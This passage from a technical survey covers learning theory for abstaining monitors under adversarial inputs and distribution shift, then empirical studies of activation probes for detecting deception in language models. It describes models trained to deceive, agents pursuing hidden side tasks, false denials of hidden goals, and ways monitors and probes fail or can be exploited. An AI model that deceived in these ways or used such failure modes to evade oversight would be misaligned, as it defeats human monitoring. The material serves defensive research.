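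With an oblivious adversary, the injected inputs stay the same whatever order the clean ones arrive in. The $n$th clean input is therefore equally likely to be any of the first $n$, and the learner abstains on it with probability at most about $2d/(\beta n)$. The expected total is of order $(d/\beta)\log T$. Giving older inputs more weight, so that the learner resolves old disagreements first, removes the logarithm. With $\beta$ of order $T^{\alpha-1}$, the result is

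$$\text{mistakes of order }T^\alpha,\qquad\text{clean abstentions of order }d\,T^{1-\alpha}.$$

The best balance gives a total of order $\sqrt{dT}$. This matches the lower bound, which Blanchard and colleagues extended to any VC dimension using several separate trees.

The upper and lower bounds match only in their rate of growth. For $d=10$ and a million inputs, the version without age weights makes at most about 10,900 mistakes and 39,000 clean abstentions on average when $\beta=\sqrt{d/T}$. The general lower bound has a constant of 1/1,024, so it guarantees a total of only about 3. The upper bounds are still far above the 480 mistakes and two clean abstentions that suffice when the learner knows the distribution.

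The oblivious result holds even if the clean inputs aren't independent and an adversary chooses them, as long as they arrive in random order. The monitor's ordinary inputs could therefore be a fixed archive of answers that its operators shuffle before mixing in the adversarial ones.

Yu and Blanchard's paper appeared at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. The other two 2026 papers are preprints, so their proofs have had less scrutiny. Blanchard and colleagues used language models to improve parts of their proofs for adaptive adversaries and for hidden labels. They report that they checked all of this work themselves.

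### Adversaries that respond to the clean inputs

An *adaptive adversary*, such as someone who probes the monitor and studies its verdicts, chooses each injected input after seeing all the earlier inputs and the learner's responses. The adversary can copy a clean input that has just arrived or aim at the gap that it left. The injected inputs therefore depend on the order in which the clean ones arrive. The proof of the abstention bound above reorders the clean inputs while keeping the injected ones fixed, so it no longer applies.

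The attackable inputs do not have this problem, because their definition allows for anything the adversary might inject. But the known proofs that few inputs are attackable rely on the structure of a particular class, and nobody has found a proof that covers all classes of finite VC dimension.

Yu and Blanchard therefore require a finite *reduction dimension*. Each version space that a limited number of labelled examples could produce from the class gives a collection of labellings on $n$ fixed inputs. If there are at most $n^D$ different collections, whichever inputs are fixed, the reduction dimension is at most $D$. This leaves few enough collections to prove a bound for all of them at once, including the one the adversary brings about. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition in any number of dimensions.

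Blanchard and colleagues improved the rates by describing each learner with a much shorter list of past inputs, which leaves fewer learners to combine. For linear classifiers in $p$ dimensions, they bound mistakes by order $T^\alpha+p^5\log^5T$ and clean abstentions by order $p^5T^{1-\alpha}\log^5T$. The dependence on $T$ is the best possible up to logarithms, but the logarithmic factors are large. In the plane, with a million inputs, $p^5\log^5T$ is about 16 million, so the bound exceeds the number of inputs and guarantees nothing.

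The table shows how the total of mistakes and clean abstentions grows when the two are best balanced, omitting logarithmic factors and the dependence on dimension. All results are for an unknown clean distribution.

| Source | Classes | Adversary | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | VC dimension 1, rectangles | adaptive | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Edelman and Goel | linear classifiers in the plane | adaptive | $T^{2/3}$ |
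| Yu and Blanchard | all with finite VC dimension | oblivious | $T^{3/4}$ |
| Yu and Blanchard | finite reduction dimension | adaptive | $T^{3/4}$ |
| Blanchard and colleagues | all with finite VC dimension | oblivious | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Blanchard and colleagues | finite reduction dimension | adaptive | $T^{1/2}$ |

Yu and Blanchard left open whether a learner can handle adaptive adversaries for every class of finite VC dimension, and Blanchard and colleagues still list the question as open. No known lower bound rules out such a learner, since the tree constructions require only an oblivious adversary.

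### When abstaining hides the label

So far the learner has seen the correct label after every input, but in some applications it sees the label only if it answers. Yu and Blanchard mention content moderation, where an abstention might trigger a cautious default. If the default is to remove the post, nobody may ever find out whether it broke the rules.

This is the reverse of the KWIK model, where the learner sees labels only after it abstains. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can learn from them instead.

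When the clean distribution is known, hiding the labels after abstentions does not change the bounds, because the potential-based learner updates its version space only after mistakes, when it always sees the label. Goel and colleagues had already noted that their 2023 algorithm could also do without labels after abstentions.

When the distribution is unknown, the learner can't simply store the labeled inputs it sees. It sees labels only for inputs it chose to answer, so the stored inputs would be a biased sample of the clean ones, and the argument from random order would no longer work. Blanchard and colleagues instead have the learner store every input without its label and use labels only after mistakes, to restrict the version space. The potential then counts the sets of stored inputs that the current version space shatters.

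The version space now depends on which mistakes the learner has made, and therefore on the order of the clean inputs. Blanchard and colleagues therefore bound the abstentions for every version space that could arise. To limit how many there are, the learner regularly discards its version space and restarts from the whole class. With $d=10$, a million inputs and $\beta=\sqrt{d/T}$, it restarts about every 44,000 inputs. Against oblivious adversaries, this gives the same tradeoff up to constant factors, plus extra abstentions on clean inputs of order $d\log^3T$. Blanchard and colleagues' bounds for adaptive adversaries also hold with hidden labels.

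All of these learners still need feedback on their mistakes, so experts would have to check the monitor's answers, most of which would be right. If experts checked only a sample, an adversary that found one wrong answer could repeat that input, and the known-distribution learner would repeat its mistake until an expert caught it.

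## When the true labelling is not among the candidates

Unanimous answers are correct on every input only if the true rule is in the version space. If no rule in a class fits the trusted labels, the class does not contain the true rule. Finding rules that fit does not establish that the class contains it, because a class without the true rule may still contain many rules that fit every label.

### Three rules that track persuasion

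Suppose the monitor's class contains three rules, each based on whether an answer persuades its readers. The first labels an answer 1 if it persuades a single reader within ten minutes, the second if it persuades that reader within an hour, and the third if it persuades most of a panel within a day. The true rule, which labels an answer 1 if it is correct, is not in the class.

| Answer | Correct label | Ten minutes | One hour | Panel | Unanimity rule |
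|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted: short, valid proof | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trusted: short proof with an arithmetic slip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment: two-page argument with a hidden flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | abstains |
| Deployment: long proof with a flaw no reader finds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| Deployment: valid proof in unfamiliar notation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |

All three rules fit the trusted labels, so all three remain candidates. To decide whether to abstain on the long proof, the monitor adds it to the trusted set with label 0 and checks whether any rule fits. None does, so it answers 1. For the same reason, it answers 1 on the short, valid proof, where that answer is right.

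Further labels may not reveal that the true labelling is missing from the class. After abstaining on the two-page argument, the monitor receives a 0 and discards the ten-minute rule, but the other two rules still give 1 on the long proof. A KWIK learner that follows the unanimity rule sees labels only for inputs on which the surviving rules disagree, so at least one of them fits whichever label arrives. The version space therefore never becomes empty, and the learner never receives evidence that its class is wrong. An adversary could submit the long proof any number of times and get a wrong answer each time.

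Experts could catch this by also checking a random sample of the monitor's answers. If they check 1% of the answers, they will find the error after about 100 submissions on average. Their label then contradicts every surviving rule, which proves the class is wrong but doesn't supply a better one.

### A few sampled rules instead of the full version space

Even if the class contains the true rule, a classifier may use only part of the version space to decide when to abstain. For example, a designer might train ten classifiers on the trusted labels and have the system abstain when they disagree. The members of such an *ensemble* can all agree on an input that another rule in the version space labels differently.

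Suppose 1,000 rules survive, of which 990 track persuasion and 10 track correctness. The unanimity rule would abstain on the long proof. But if the designer draws ten rules at random, there is about a 90% chance that all ten track persuasion, in which case the ensemble gives the wrong answer instead of abstaining. The designer would have to draw 299 rules for a 95% chance of including at least one that tracks correctness.

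Thresholds are easier to sample. Suppose the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, and the ensemble has five thresholds drawn at random from it. On inputs spread evenly over the gap, the ensemble abstains 67% of the time, answers correctly 29% of the time and is wrong 5% of the time. With ten thresholds, the error rate falls to 1.5%.

These figures assume that the classifiers are random draws from the version space, which training does not necessarily produce. Classifiers with the same design and training method may all learn the same kind of rule, in which case adding more would make little difference.

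Searching directly for disagreement is more reliable than relying on the ensemble's agreement. As in the earlier two-label check, the designer can give the new input the label opposite to the ensemble's answer and train another classifier. If it can't fit all the labels, either no rule in the class fits them or training failed to find one that does. The search can find a rule the ensemble missed, but only if that rule is in the class.

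### Bounding how wrong the class can be

Some guarantees replace realizability with the assumption that a rule in the class is nearly right. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, by Szita and Szepesvári, does this for numerical outputs. According to *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, by Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), if some rule in the class is within a known distance $\Delta$ of the truth, the learner can limit its abstentions, but its answers may be off by slightly more than $2\Delta$.

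A finite class without noise shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose $\Delta=0.1$, so that some rule in the class is always within 0.1 of the truth. The learner keeps every rule that has been within 0.1 of all labels so far, so it never discards this one. If the surviving rules' outputs on a new input span at most 0.2, the learner answers with the midpoint, which is within 0.1 of the nearly right rule and so within 0.2 of the truth. If the outputs span more than 0.2, the learner abstains and sees the label. No label can be within 0.1 of both the highest and the lowest output, so at least one rule is removed. With $N$ rules, there are at most $N-1$ abstentions, the same as for enumeration in a realizable problem. Szita and Szepesvári found that, in general, agnostic KWIK learning can be substantially slower than the standard kind, even on simple problems.

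The guarantee holds after the inputs change only if $\Delta$ also covers the new inputs, and trusted labels on the old inputs cannot establish that. The guarantee is also weak for labels of 0 and 1 if distance means the largest error on any input, because a rule that is wrong on even one input is then at distance 1 from the true labelling. The persuasion rules are wrong on the long proof, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the guarantee allows any answer.

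Zhang and Chaudhuri instead assume that the true labelling differs from some rule in the class on at most $l$ inputs, and that the learner sees the correct label after every response. If the class contains only one rule, this is like the earlier example of exceptions to a default label, so a learner with a budget of fewer than $l$ mistakes can face unlimited abstentions. For some infinite classes of Littlestone dimension $d$, the budget must be at least $l+d$ mistakes. Both limits hold even if the learner chooses answers at random.

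For a finite class of $N$ rules and a budget of $k\ge l$ mistakes, the total number of mistakes and abstentions is at most

$$e(k+1)\,N^{1/(k+1-l)}.$$

With 1,000 rules and two exceptions, this is about 8,200 if two mistakes are allowed, 344 if three are allowed and 136 if four are allowed. If the class contained the true rule, allowing two mistakes would limit the total to 18.

This bound holds for every sequence, but $l$ has to include exceptions among the deployment inputs. If a shift brings in a thousand different long proofs with flaws no reader finds, the persuasion rules are wrong on all of them. The monitor's designers would then have to allow at least a thousand mistakes, and they could not have learned this from the trusted labels.

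### Agreement with the best rule in the class

Another approach changes what counts as a correct answer. A classifier is *pointwise-competitive* if, whenever it answers, it gives the same answer as the rule in the class with the lowest error rate under the trusted distribution. If several rules tie, it must match all of them. Wiener and El-Yaniv introduced this goal in 2011 with the LESS algorithm. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv improved on LESS in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*.

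Both algorithms find the rule with the fewest errors on the trusted sample, then keep every rule whose error rate on the sample is within a margin of that rule's. The margin is wide enough that, with high probability, the best rule is kept. The algorithms answer only where all the kept rules agree. To check for agreement on a new input, they can force each label in turn, refit, and test whether the error rate on the sample stays within the margin.

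LESS uses a margin of order $1/\sqrt m$ for $m$ labelled examples, up to logarithms. Its improved version, ILESS, uses a margin that shrinks almost as fast as $1/m$ when the best rule is nearly perfect. The bound on ILESS's abstentions also doesn't need an assumption about the noise that earlier bounds for LESS required.

Suppose every labelling in the monitor's class is a threshold on the score, but the correct label is 1 only for scores from 0.40 up to 0.95. Answers scoring above 0.95 were written to exploit the scoring procedure, so their correct label is 0. If the scores of trusted inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best threshold is 0.40, with an error rate of 5%. With 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, the margin is about 21 percentage points for LESS and 5 for ILESS. LESS therefore abstains on about 41% of inputs, and ILESS on about 10%.

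More labels would bring both abstention rates towards zero in this example, but the 5% error rate would remain. The classifier answers 1 on inputs above 0.95, as the best threshold does, so it is pointwise-competitive even though those answers are wrong.

In general, even the abstention rate may not fall to zero. Two rules that each have an error rate of $R^*$ can disagree on up to $2R^*$ of the inputs if they err on different inputs. The disagreement coefficient $\theta$ then limits the abstention rate to roughly $2\theta R^*$, plus a term that shrinks as labels accumulate. With $\theta=2$ and $R^*=5\%$, the first term is 20%. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv prove that an abstention rate proportional to $R^*+1/m$, up to logarithmic factors, is possible exactly when $\theta$ grows no faster than a power of a logarithm.

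The guarantee covers each input separately, so a change in the inputs doesn't affect whether the classifier's answers match those of the old best rule. But that rule may no longer be the best. Suppose the deployment inputs are spread evenly between 0.94 and 1. The old best rule, a threshold at 0.40, labels all of them 1 and is wrong on 83%. A threshold at 1 labels practically all of them 0 and is wrong on only 17%, but the classifier discarded it because its error rate under the trusted distribution was 55%. All the rules the classifier kept label these inputs 1, so it never abstains, and it has an error rate of 83% while fulfilling its guarantee.

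In a realizable problem, the true rule is among the candidates and has zero error under every distribution. Another rule may tie with it on the trusted inputs, but a pointwise-competitive classifier then abstains wherever the two disagree. If the true rule is missing, the rules that tie may all give the same wrong answer on some inputs, and the classifier will give that answer instead of abstaining.

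### Candidate rules that can abstain

If the rules in a class may abstain, they can do so on inputs they would otherwise label wrongly. Gangrade and colleagues give the example of a smart speaker that handles easy requests and sends hard ones to a larger model on a server. No rule simple enough to run on the speaker is right about every request, so even the best one has to keep sending some to the server.

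Their learner is compared with the candidate rule that abstains least among those that make no errors on the whole sequence. An error-free rule always exists because the class includes one that abstains on everything. The learner sees the correct label only when it abstains, and it then discards any rule whose answer contradicts that label. If all the remaining rules give the same response, the learner gives it too. Otherwise, it abstains with a small probability $p$ and gives one of their answers the rest of the time.

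The monitor's class might contain nine persuasion rules, each abstaining on proofs above a different length, and a tenth rule that always abstains. On a long flawed proof, some rules answer 1 and others abstain. The monitor then abstains with probability $p$ and otherwise answers 1. If it abstains, it sees the label and removes every rule that answered 1. Each of the nine rules therefore causes fewer than $1/p$ mistakes on average. Over $T$ inputs, the monitor abstains on average at most $pT$ times more than the best error-free rule. With a million inputs and $p=0.3\%$, it averages at most 3,000 mistakes and 3,000 extra abstentions.

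The best error-free rule is defined over the entire sequence, including deployment inputs, so it remains meaningful after the inputs change. The guarantee also holds against an adaptive adversary. But it requires labels during deployment, and thousands of mistakes may be too many. For $N$ rules, the best balance between mistakes and extra abstentions makes both of order $\sqrt{NT}$, up to logarithms. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no learner can improve the tradeoff's dependence on $T$, even when inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

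### Labels with random errors

A wrong label can remove the true rule from the version space even if the class contains it. If the true threshold is 0.40 and an expert mistakenly labels 0.50 with 0, only thresholds above 0.50 survive. They all give 0 on an input of 0.45, whose true label is 1. A learner with noisy labels therefore can't safely discard a rule after a single contradiction.

Heinzler's (2025) master's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, adds this kind of noise to Goel and colleagues' model of clean and injected inputs. The class consists of thresholds, including the true one, and the learner knows the clean distribution. Each label is wrong with the same probability $\eta < 1/2$, whether the input is clean or injected.

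The learner abstains inside the gap and answers outside it. It updates the gap only after collecting $M$ labels from the gap's middle third, which contains a third of the gap's clean probability. Wherever the true threshold is, at least half of these $M$ inputs lie on one side of it. Every threshold in the outer third on that side mislabels all of those inputs, so its error rate on the sample is noticeably higher than that of the true threshold. The learner removes such thresholds, which shrinks the gap by at least a third with high probability, even if an adversary chooses where the inputs fall within the middle third.

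On average, the learner makes at most one more mistake than the true threshold, and its clean abstentions are of order $\log^2 T$. With a million inputs and 10% of labels wrong, $M$ is about 345, and the bound is about 28,000 clean abstentions. Without noise, the unanimity rule abstains on at most about 28. (One step of the proof fails for the stated cut-off on error rates. Halving the cut-off and doubling $M$ repairs it and raises the bound to about 49,000.)

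Heinzler notes that the result also holds when the error probability varies between inputs, provided it stays below a fixed limit under one half. This covers occasional errors but not systematic ones. If experts accept 70% of the answers that contain a certain subtle fallacy, most labels for those answers are wrong, and more labels would only add evidence for the wrong rule.

The adversary is also not allowed to inject inputs from regions where the clean distribution has zero probability, so the guarantee doesn't cover a shift to an entirely new kind of input. Extending the guarantee to classes of higher VC dimension is an open problem, and so is extending it to learners that risk answers inside the gap. An adversary could prevent such a learner from updating by sending inputs only from the outer thirds, where the learner might keep making mistakes.

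### Enlarging the class

Using a larger class to fix a missing rule makes it more likely that the true rule is included, but also leaves more room for the candidates to disagree. In the example where the correct label is 1 only from 0.40 up to 0.95, if the trusted inputs never exceed 0.90, a threshold at 0.40 fits every trusted label, so nothing in the trusted data shows that the class of thresholds lacks the true rule.

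The table shows how the unanimity rule performs with three classes when deployment inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The four trusted labels are at 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, as before. The 999 trusted labels are at inputs spread evenly between 0 and 0.90, and the abstention rates for that case are averages.

| Class | Abstentions, 4 labels | Abstentions, 999 labels | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
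| Thresholds | 25% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Intervals | 35% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Unions of up to two intervals | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The true rule is an interval, and using intervals as the candidates instead of thresholds raises the abstention rate by about 10 percentage points. Half of the added abstentions are on inputs between 0.90 and 0.95, which the thresholds label correctly. If all deployment inputs were above 0.95, the monitor would mislabel every one with thresholds and abstain on every one with intervals.

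The class of unions of two intervals also contains the true rule, but it makes the monitor useless. However many trusted labels there are, a very narrow interval or gap can switch the label of any new input and still fit them, so every new input is again in dispute. The same happens with any class flexible enough to fit either label on every new input.

For finite classes, the worst-case limits grow with the number of rules. Going from a thousand rules to a million raises the enumeration algorithm's limit from 999 abstentions to 999,999, but the halving algorithm's limit only from nine mistakes to 19. Designers who know which rule is missing can avoid most of this increase by adding only that rule. Adding the correctness rule to the three persuasion rules raises the limit from two abstentions to three, and the monitor then abstains on the long proof.

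A learner that may make mistakes can also use a larger class. Going from thresholds to unions of two intervals raises the VC dimension from 1 to 4. For a known clean distribution and a million inputs, this raises the potential-based learner's limit on mistakes from 48 to 192 and leaves its limit on clean abstentions at two. But this learner needs feedback on its mistakes throughout deployment.

Designers can measure the abstention rate without labels, but they can't use it to tell whether the true labelling rule is among the candidates. If they shrink the set of candidates until the monitor answers often enough, they may remove the true rule, and the only visible effect would be fewer abstentions.

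## Language models judged outside the trusted labels

The theory so far assumes that someone can describe the class of candidate rules, but nobody can do that for a monitor built on a large neural network. Researchers have still tried to apply the same ideas to them, and have measured how these monitors behave on inputs unlike their labeled examples.

### A proposal to ask about ambiguous cases

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested KWIK learning as a starting point for systems that ask a human whenever their training leaves a case open. The paper called this problem *inductive ambiguity identification* and illustrated it with a parable about a US Army neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Every picture of a Soviet tank came from a sunny day and every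 picture of an American tank from a cloudy one, so the network learned only to judge brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would notice it had no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about them. *Inductive ambiguity*, a page on the forum LessWrong, notes that a human in this position might ask which category the trainer meant, or produce new pictures that distinguish the possible categories.

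A KWIK learner would keep both "tank type" and "brightness" as candidate rules and abstain on a bright picture of an American tank. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that a system would, after some period, make no significant mistakes, and they cited KWIK as a precedent. They also considered *conformal prediction*, which outputs a set of labels that contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases. They rejected that level of confidence because even one error might be unacceptable, and noted that the method relies on exchangeable inputs.

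Taylor and colleagues suggested extending KWIK to classes as complex as neural networks, but left open which guarantees would still hold. They noted that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of rules, and that the class had to contain a correct rule. The agnostic version dropped that requirement, but could need a number of labels exponential in the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

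*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applied the unanimity rule to language. Its system translates a question into the symbols of a database query. Each candidate mapping assigns every word a collection of symbols, and the output for a question is the sum of its words' collections. From "area of Iowa", "cities in Iowa" and "cities in Ohio", the system can work out "area of Ohio" by adding the outputs for "area of Iowa" and "cities in Ohio" and subtracting the output for "cities in Iowa". Every mapping that fits the three examples gives the same result, much as every set of weights gave the same cost for one edge in the KWIK path-finding example.

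The system tests for unanimity by comparing only two mappings. It picks the first from the interior of the set of surviving mappings and draws the second at random from a small ball around it. If any surviving mappings disagree on an input, those that agree with the first mapping there form a slice of the set with no volume, so the second mapping lands in that slice with probability zero. This guarantee, which an ensemble of ten classifiers lacks, holds because the output depends linearly on the mapping and the set of surviving mappings is convex.

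On GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions, every answer the system gave was correct. It recovered 70% of the individual symbols and 59% of the complete queries. However, the data violate the system's assumptions, so the theorem did not guarantee this perfect precision.

The two-mapping test doesn't carry over to neural networks, because the parameter settings that fit a set of labels do not form a convex set. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Lee, Yao and Finn, keeps part of the idea by training several classifiers that fit the trusted labels but disagree on unlabelled deployment inputs. It then uses a few deployment labels to choose between them. The search for disagreement resembles Rejectron's, but its purpose is to select a classifier rather than to abstain.

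Most later experiments on language models test one *probe* at a time. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. None of the experiments below computes a full version space, but several compare probes that fit the same kind of trusted data. If such probes disagree on the inputs where some of them fail, a monitor could use that disagreement as a signal to abstain.

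### Probes trained on easy, truthful answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. In one of their 12 datasets, the model judges whether an addition is right. With Alice in the prompt it accepts 20 + 31 = 51, and with Bob it accepts 20 + 31 = 61, because Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's, so both the difficulty of the questions and the honesty of the answers changed between training and testing.

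They report results as *AUROC*, the probability that the probe scores a randomly drawn true statement higher than a randomly drawn false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round gets 0.

On Bob's hard questions, a probe that learned to reproduce Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 when scored against the truth. On Alice's hard questions, a probe trained on correct labels reached 0.87. The best method trained only on Alice's easy questions reached 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. These models therefore encoded the correct answer in a usable form even while giving a wrong one.

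Probes on middle layers mostly continued to follow the truth when the name changed from Alice to Bob, but probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers. For most methods, performance on Alice's easy questions poorly predicted performance on Bob's hard ones. So probes could fit the trusted labels about equally well and still perform differently after the shift.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect the shift. They recorded the outputs of the probes on all layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for a new question departed from the usual pattern. With the best probes, this measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of Bob's errors. A monitor could abstain when the departure exceeds a cut-off, but Mallen and colleagues warn that a cut-off set on easy questions might also flag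 hard questions with truthful answers as abnormal.

*Legible Failures* (2026) compares a probe's output with the model's answer. Each prompt assigns obligations to several entities and then asks about one of them. Across eight models, when the model answered incorrectly, the probe identified the right obligation in 47% to 80% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing among the four in the prompt. The degree of disagreement between the probe and the answer distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.95. It predicted errors better than the probe's confidence did, which fits the earlier example of a neural network that was confident in a region outside its training data.

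### Two probes that fit the same labels

The clearest measurement of two probes separating comes from a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026). A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report the bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. If all the trusted examples involve allies, "the true bit" and "the answer the task calls for" are the same label on every example, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. On rival examples the two labels are always opposites, so if a probe trained on allies is scored against each label, its two AUROCs add up to exactly 1.

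Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for deceiving rivals until it deceived them every time. At the model's final layer, a truth probe trained on allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, while one trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same activations. The low score alone therefore does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. However, the second probe had the advantage of more training examples, including labelled ones from rivals. It may also have detected a retained copy of the prompt, which states the bit.

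In a related experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes under the same system prompt. One was trained on ally trials under that prompt and the other on ally trials under a different prompt. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

One probe ranks 98.6% of pairs correctly and the other 8.0%, so they disagree on the order of at least 90.6% of pairs. A monitor that used both could have detected the ambiguity without any labels from rivals. The share of individual answers they classify differently could be lower, because it also depends on each probe's cut-off.

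The choice of training examples often has a large effect on a probe's performance. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Their best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. Choosing the right probe in deployment would require knowing the type of deception in advance.

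### Probes that fail together

Disagreement among probes doesn't help if they have all learned the same wrong feature. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier probes on three models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The test set pairs each character's false answers with true answers that the same model gave as an ordinary assistant.

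In one version, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can do well just by recognising the character's prompt. In another, both the true and the false answer follow the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues also built three tests that separate truth from something that usually accompanies it:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt make a false answer likelier than a true one.
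- In the persona-belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes something false.
- In the compliance test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to prefer "(13)" to "[11]".

The table gives the AUROCs of six of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
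| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus orders to answer falsely (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

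All six probes do fairly well with separate prompts, but the earlier ones differ widely in accuracy with a shared prompt. The probe in the fifth row ranks 90.1% of pairs correctly on average and the "Did you lie?" probe only 32.8%, so the two must disagree on at least 57% of pairs.

On the compliance test, the earlier probes in the first, fourth and fifth rows rank only 10.5%, 14.1% and 3.2% of pairs correctly. These add up to less than 28%, so all three probes are wrong on at least 72% of pairs. In an ensemble, they would rarely disagree on this test and would usually be wrong, like the three rules that track persuasion. Another earlier probe, not in the table, had an AUROC of 0.956 for compliance, but only 0.196 with separate prompts. Anyone who had tested it on ordinary lies would have reversed its scores, which would have made it fail the compliance test too.

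The new probe's training data include questions where the prompt tells the model to give a false answer, so obeying the prompt and telling the truth have opposite labels. This is like showing the tank classifier an American tank on a sunny day. But the designers had to suspect that a probe might track compliance before they could collect such examples, and other unwanted features probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special tests, but its AUROC with a shared prompt was only 0.171.

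*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar failure. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but they did poorly when a model told users what they wanted to hear, or when the prompt asked for dishonesty, so that false statements were expected. Good transfer among the five types did not predict these failures. Training on all the types together solved the problem, but that requires labelled examples of the difficult types.

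### Other wording, other models and stricter cut-offs

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes trained only on plainly worded contrasts failed after trivial changes of style. Adding four styles to the training data made them work on unseen styles too. One type of probe detected that the model was working under a deceptive instruction, whether or not the model had deceived anyone. This type is unsuitable for a monitor that has to judge the answer itself.

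The five probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) had AUROCs between 0.948 and 1.000 on data like their training data. Four of them stayed above 0.95 on a new set where, as in training, only the system prompt determined whether an answer was deceptive. On role-playing scenarios where the deception lay in the answer's content, the best probe reached only 0.706. An earlier probe on the larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.964 on those scenarios, so model size may also matter.

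AUROC can also make a probe look more useful than it is. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for false claims by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. With a cut-off that flags 2% of neutral turns, the probe catches 56.8% of the trajectories that contain such claims, but with one that flags 1%, it catches only 18.9%. A monitor that abstained only when the probe's score was above the stricter cut-off would pass most of the deceptive trajectories.

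### Broader training data

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that probes can still work after a shift. It collects 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. Almost all the labels can be checked against the transcript or well-known facts. For example, the model may report a result that contradicts the output of a tool it has just used.

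The probes were tested on agents that carry out tasks with software tools. In some runs, the agent was also instructed to complete a hidden task that the user had not requested. After each step, the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" was added, and the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No" were compared. On one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, while the best monitor that read only the agent's actions had 0.977. On another set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. Performance improved with more training data.

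Probes can also distinguish between models whose transcripts look the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, although one of them has it. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts are structurally identical. A probe with cut-offs set on data like its training data detected 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) had found probes ineffective in this setting, so that result does not reflect a general limit of probes.

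These results strongly support varied training data but provide no guarantee for new inputs. The training data are mostly artificial, and the hidden tasks came from instructions. On the second set of scenarios, more general questions caused false alarms in long runs, so Hollinsworth and colleagues asked specifically about a hidden side task. Operators of a deployed monitor may not know what to ask about.

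In tests with models trained to lie, the labels may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues found evidence that some of these models may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that detectors trained on simple lies might well generalise to strategic deception, but that researchers cannot yet test whether they do.

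*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) applies learning theory to the problem. In its *Aligned-PAC* model, the learner sees several proxies for the intended goal, each with its own loss, distribution of examples and acceptable level of loss. The aim is to determine how many proxies from a family the learner must see to do well on the rest. For the monitor, the proxies might be short proofs, historical claims and computer programs. A guarantee of this kind could cover a new type of answer, but only under an assumption that connects it to the types the learner has seen. The distributional guarantees rely on the same kind of assumption about individual inputs.

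### Choosing the best of n answers

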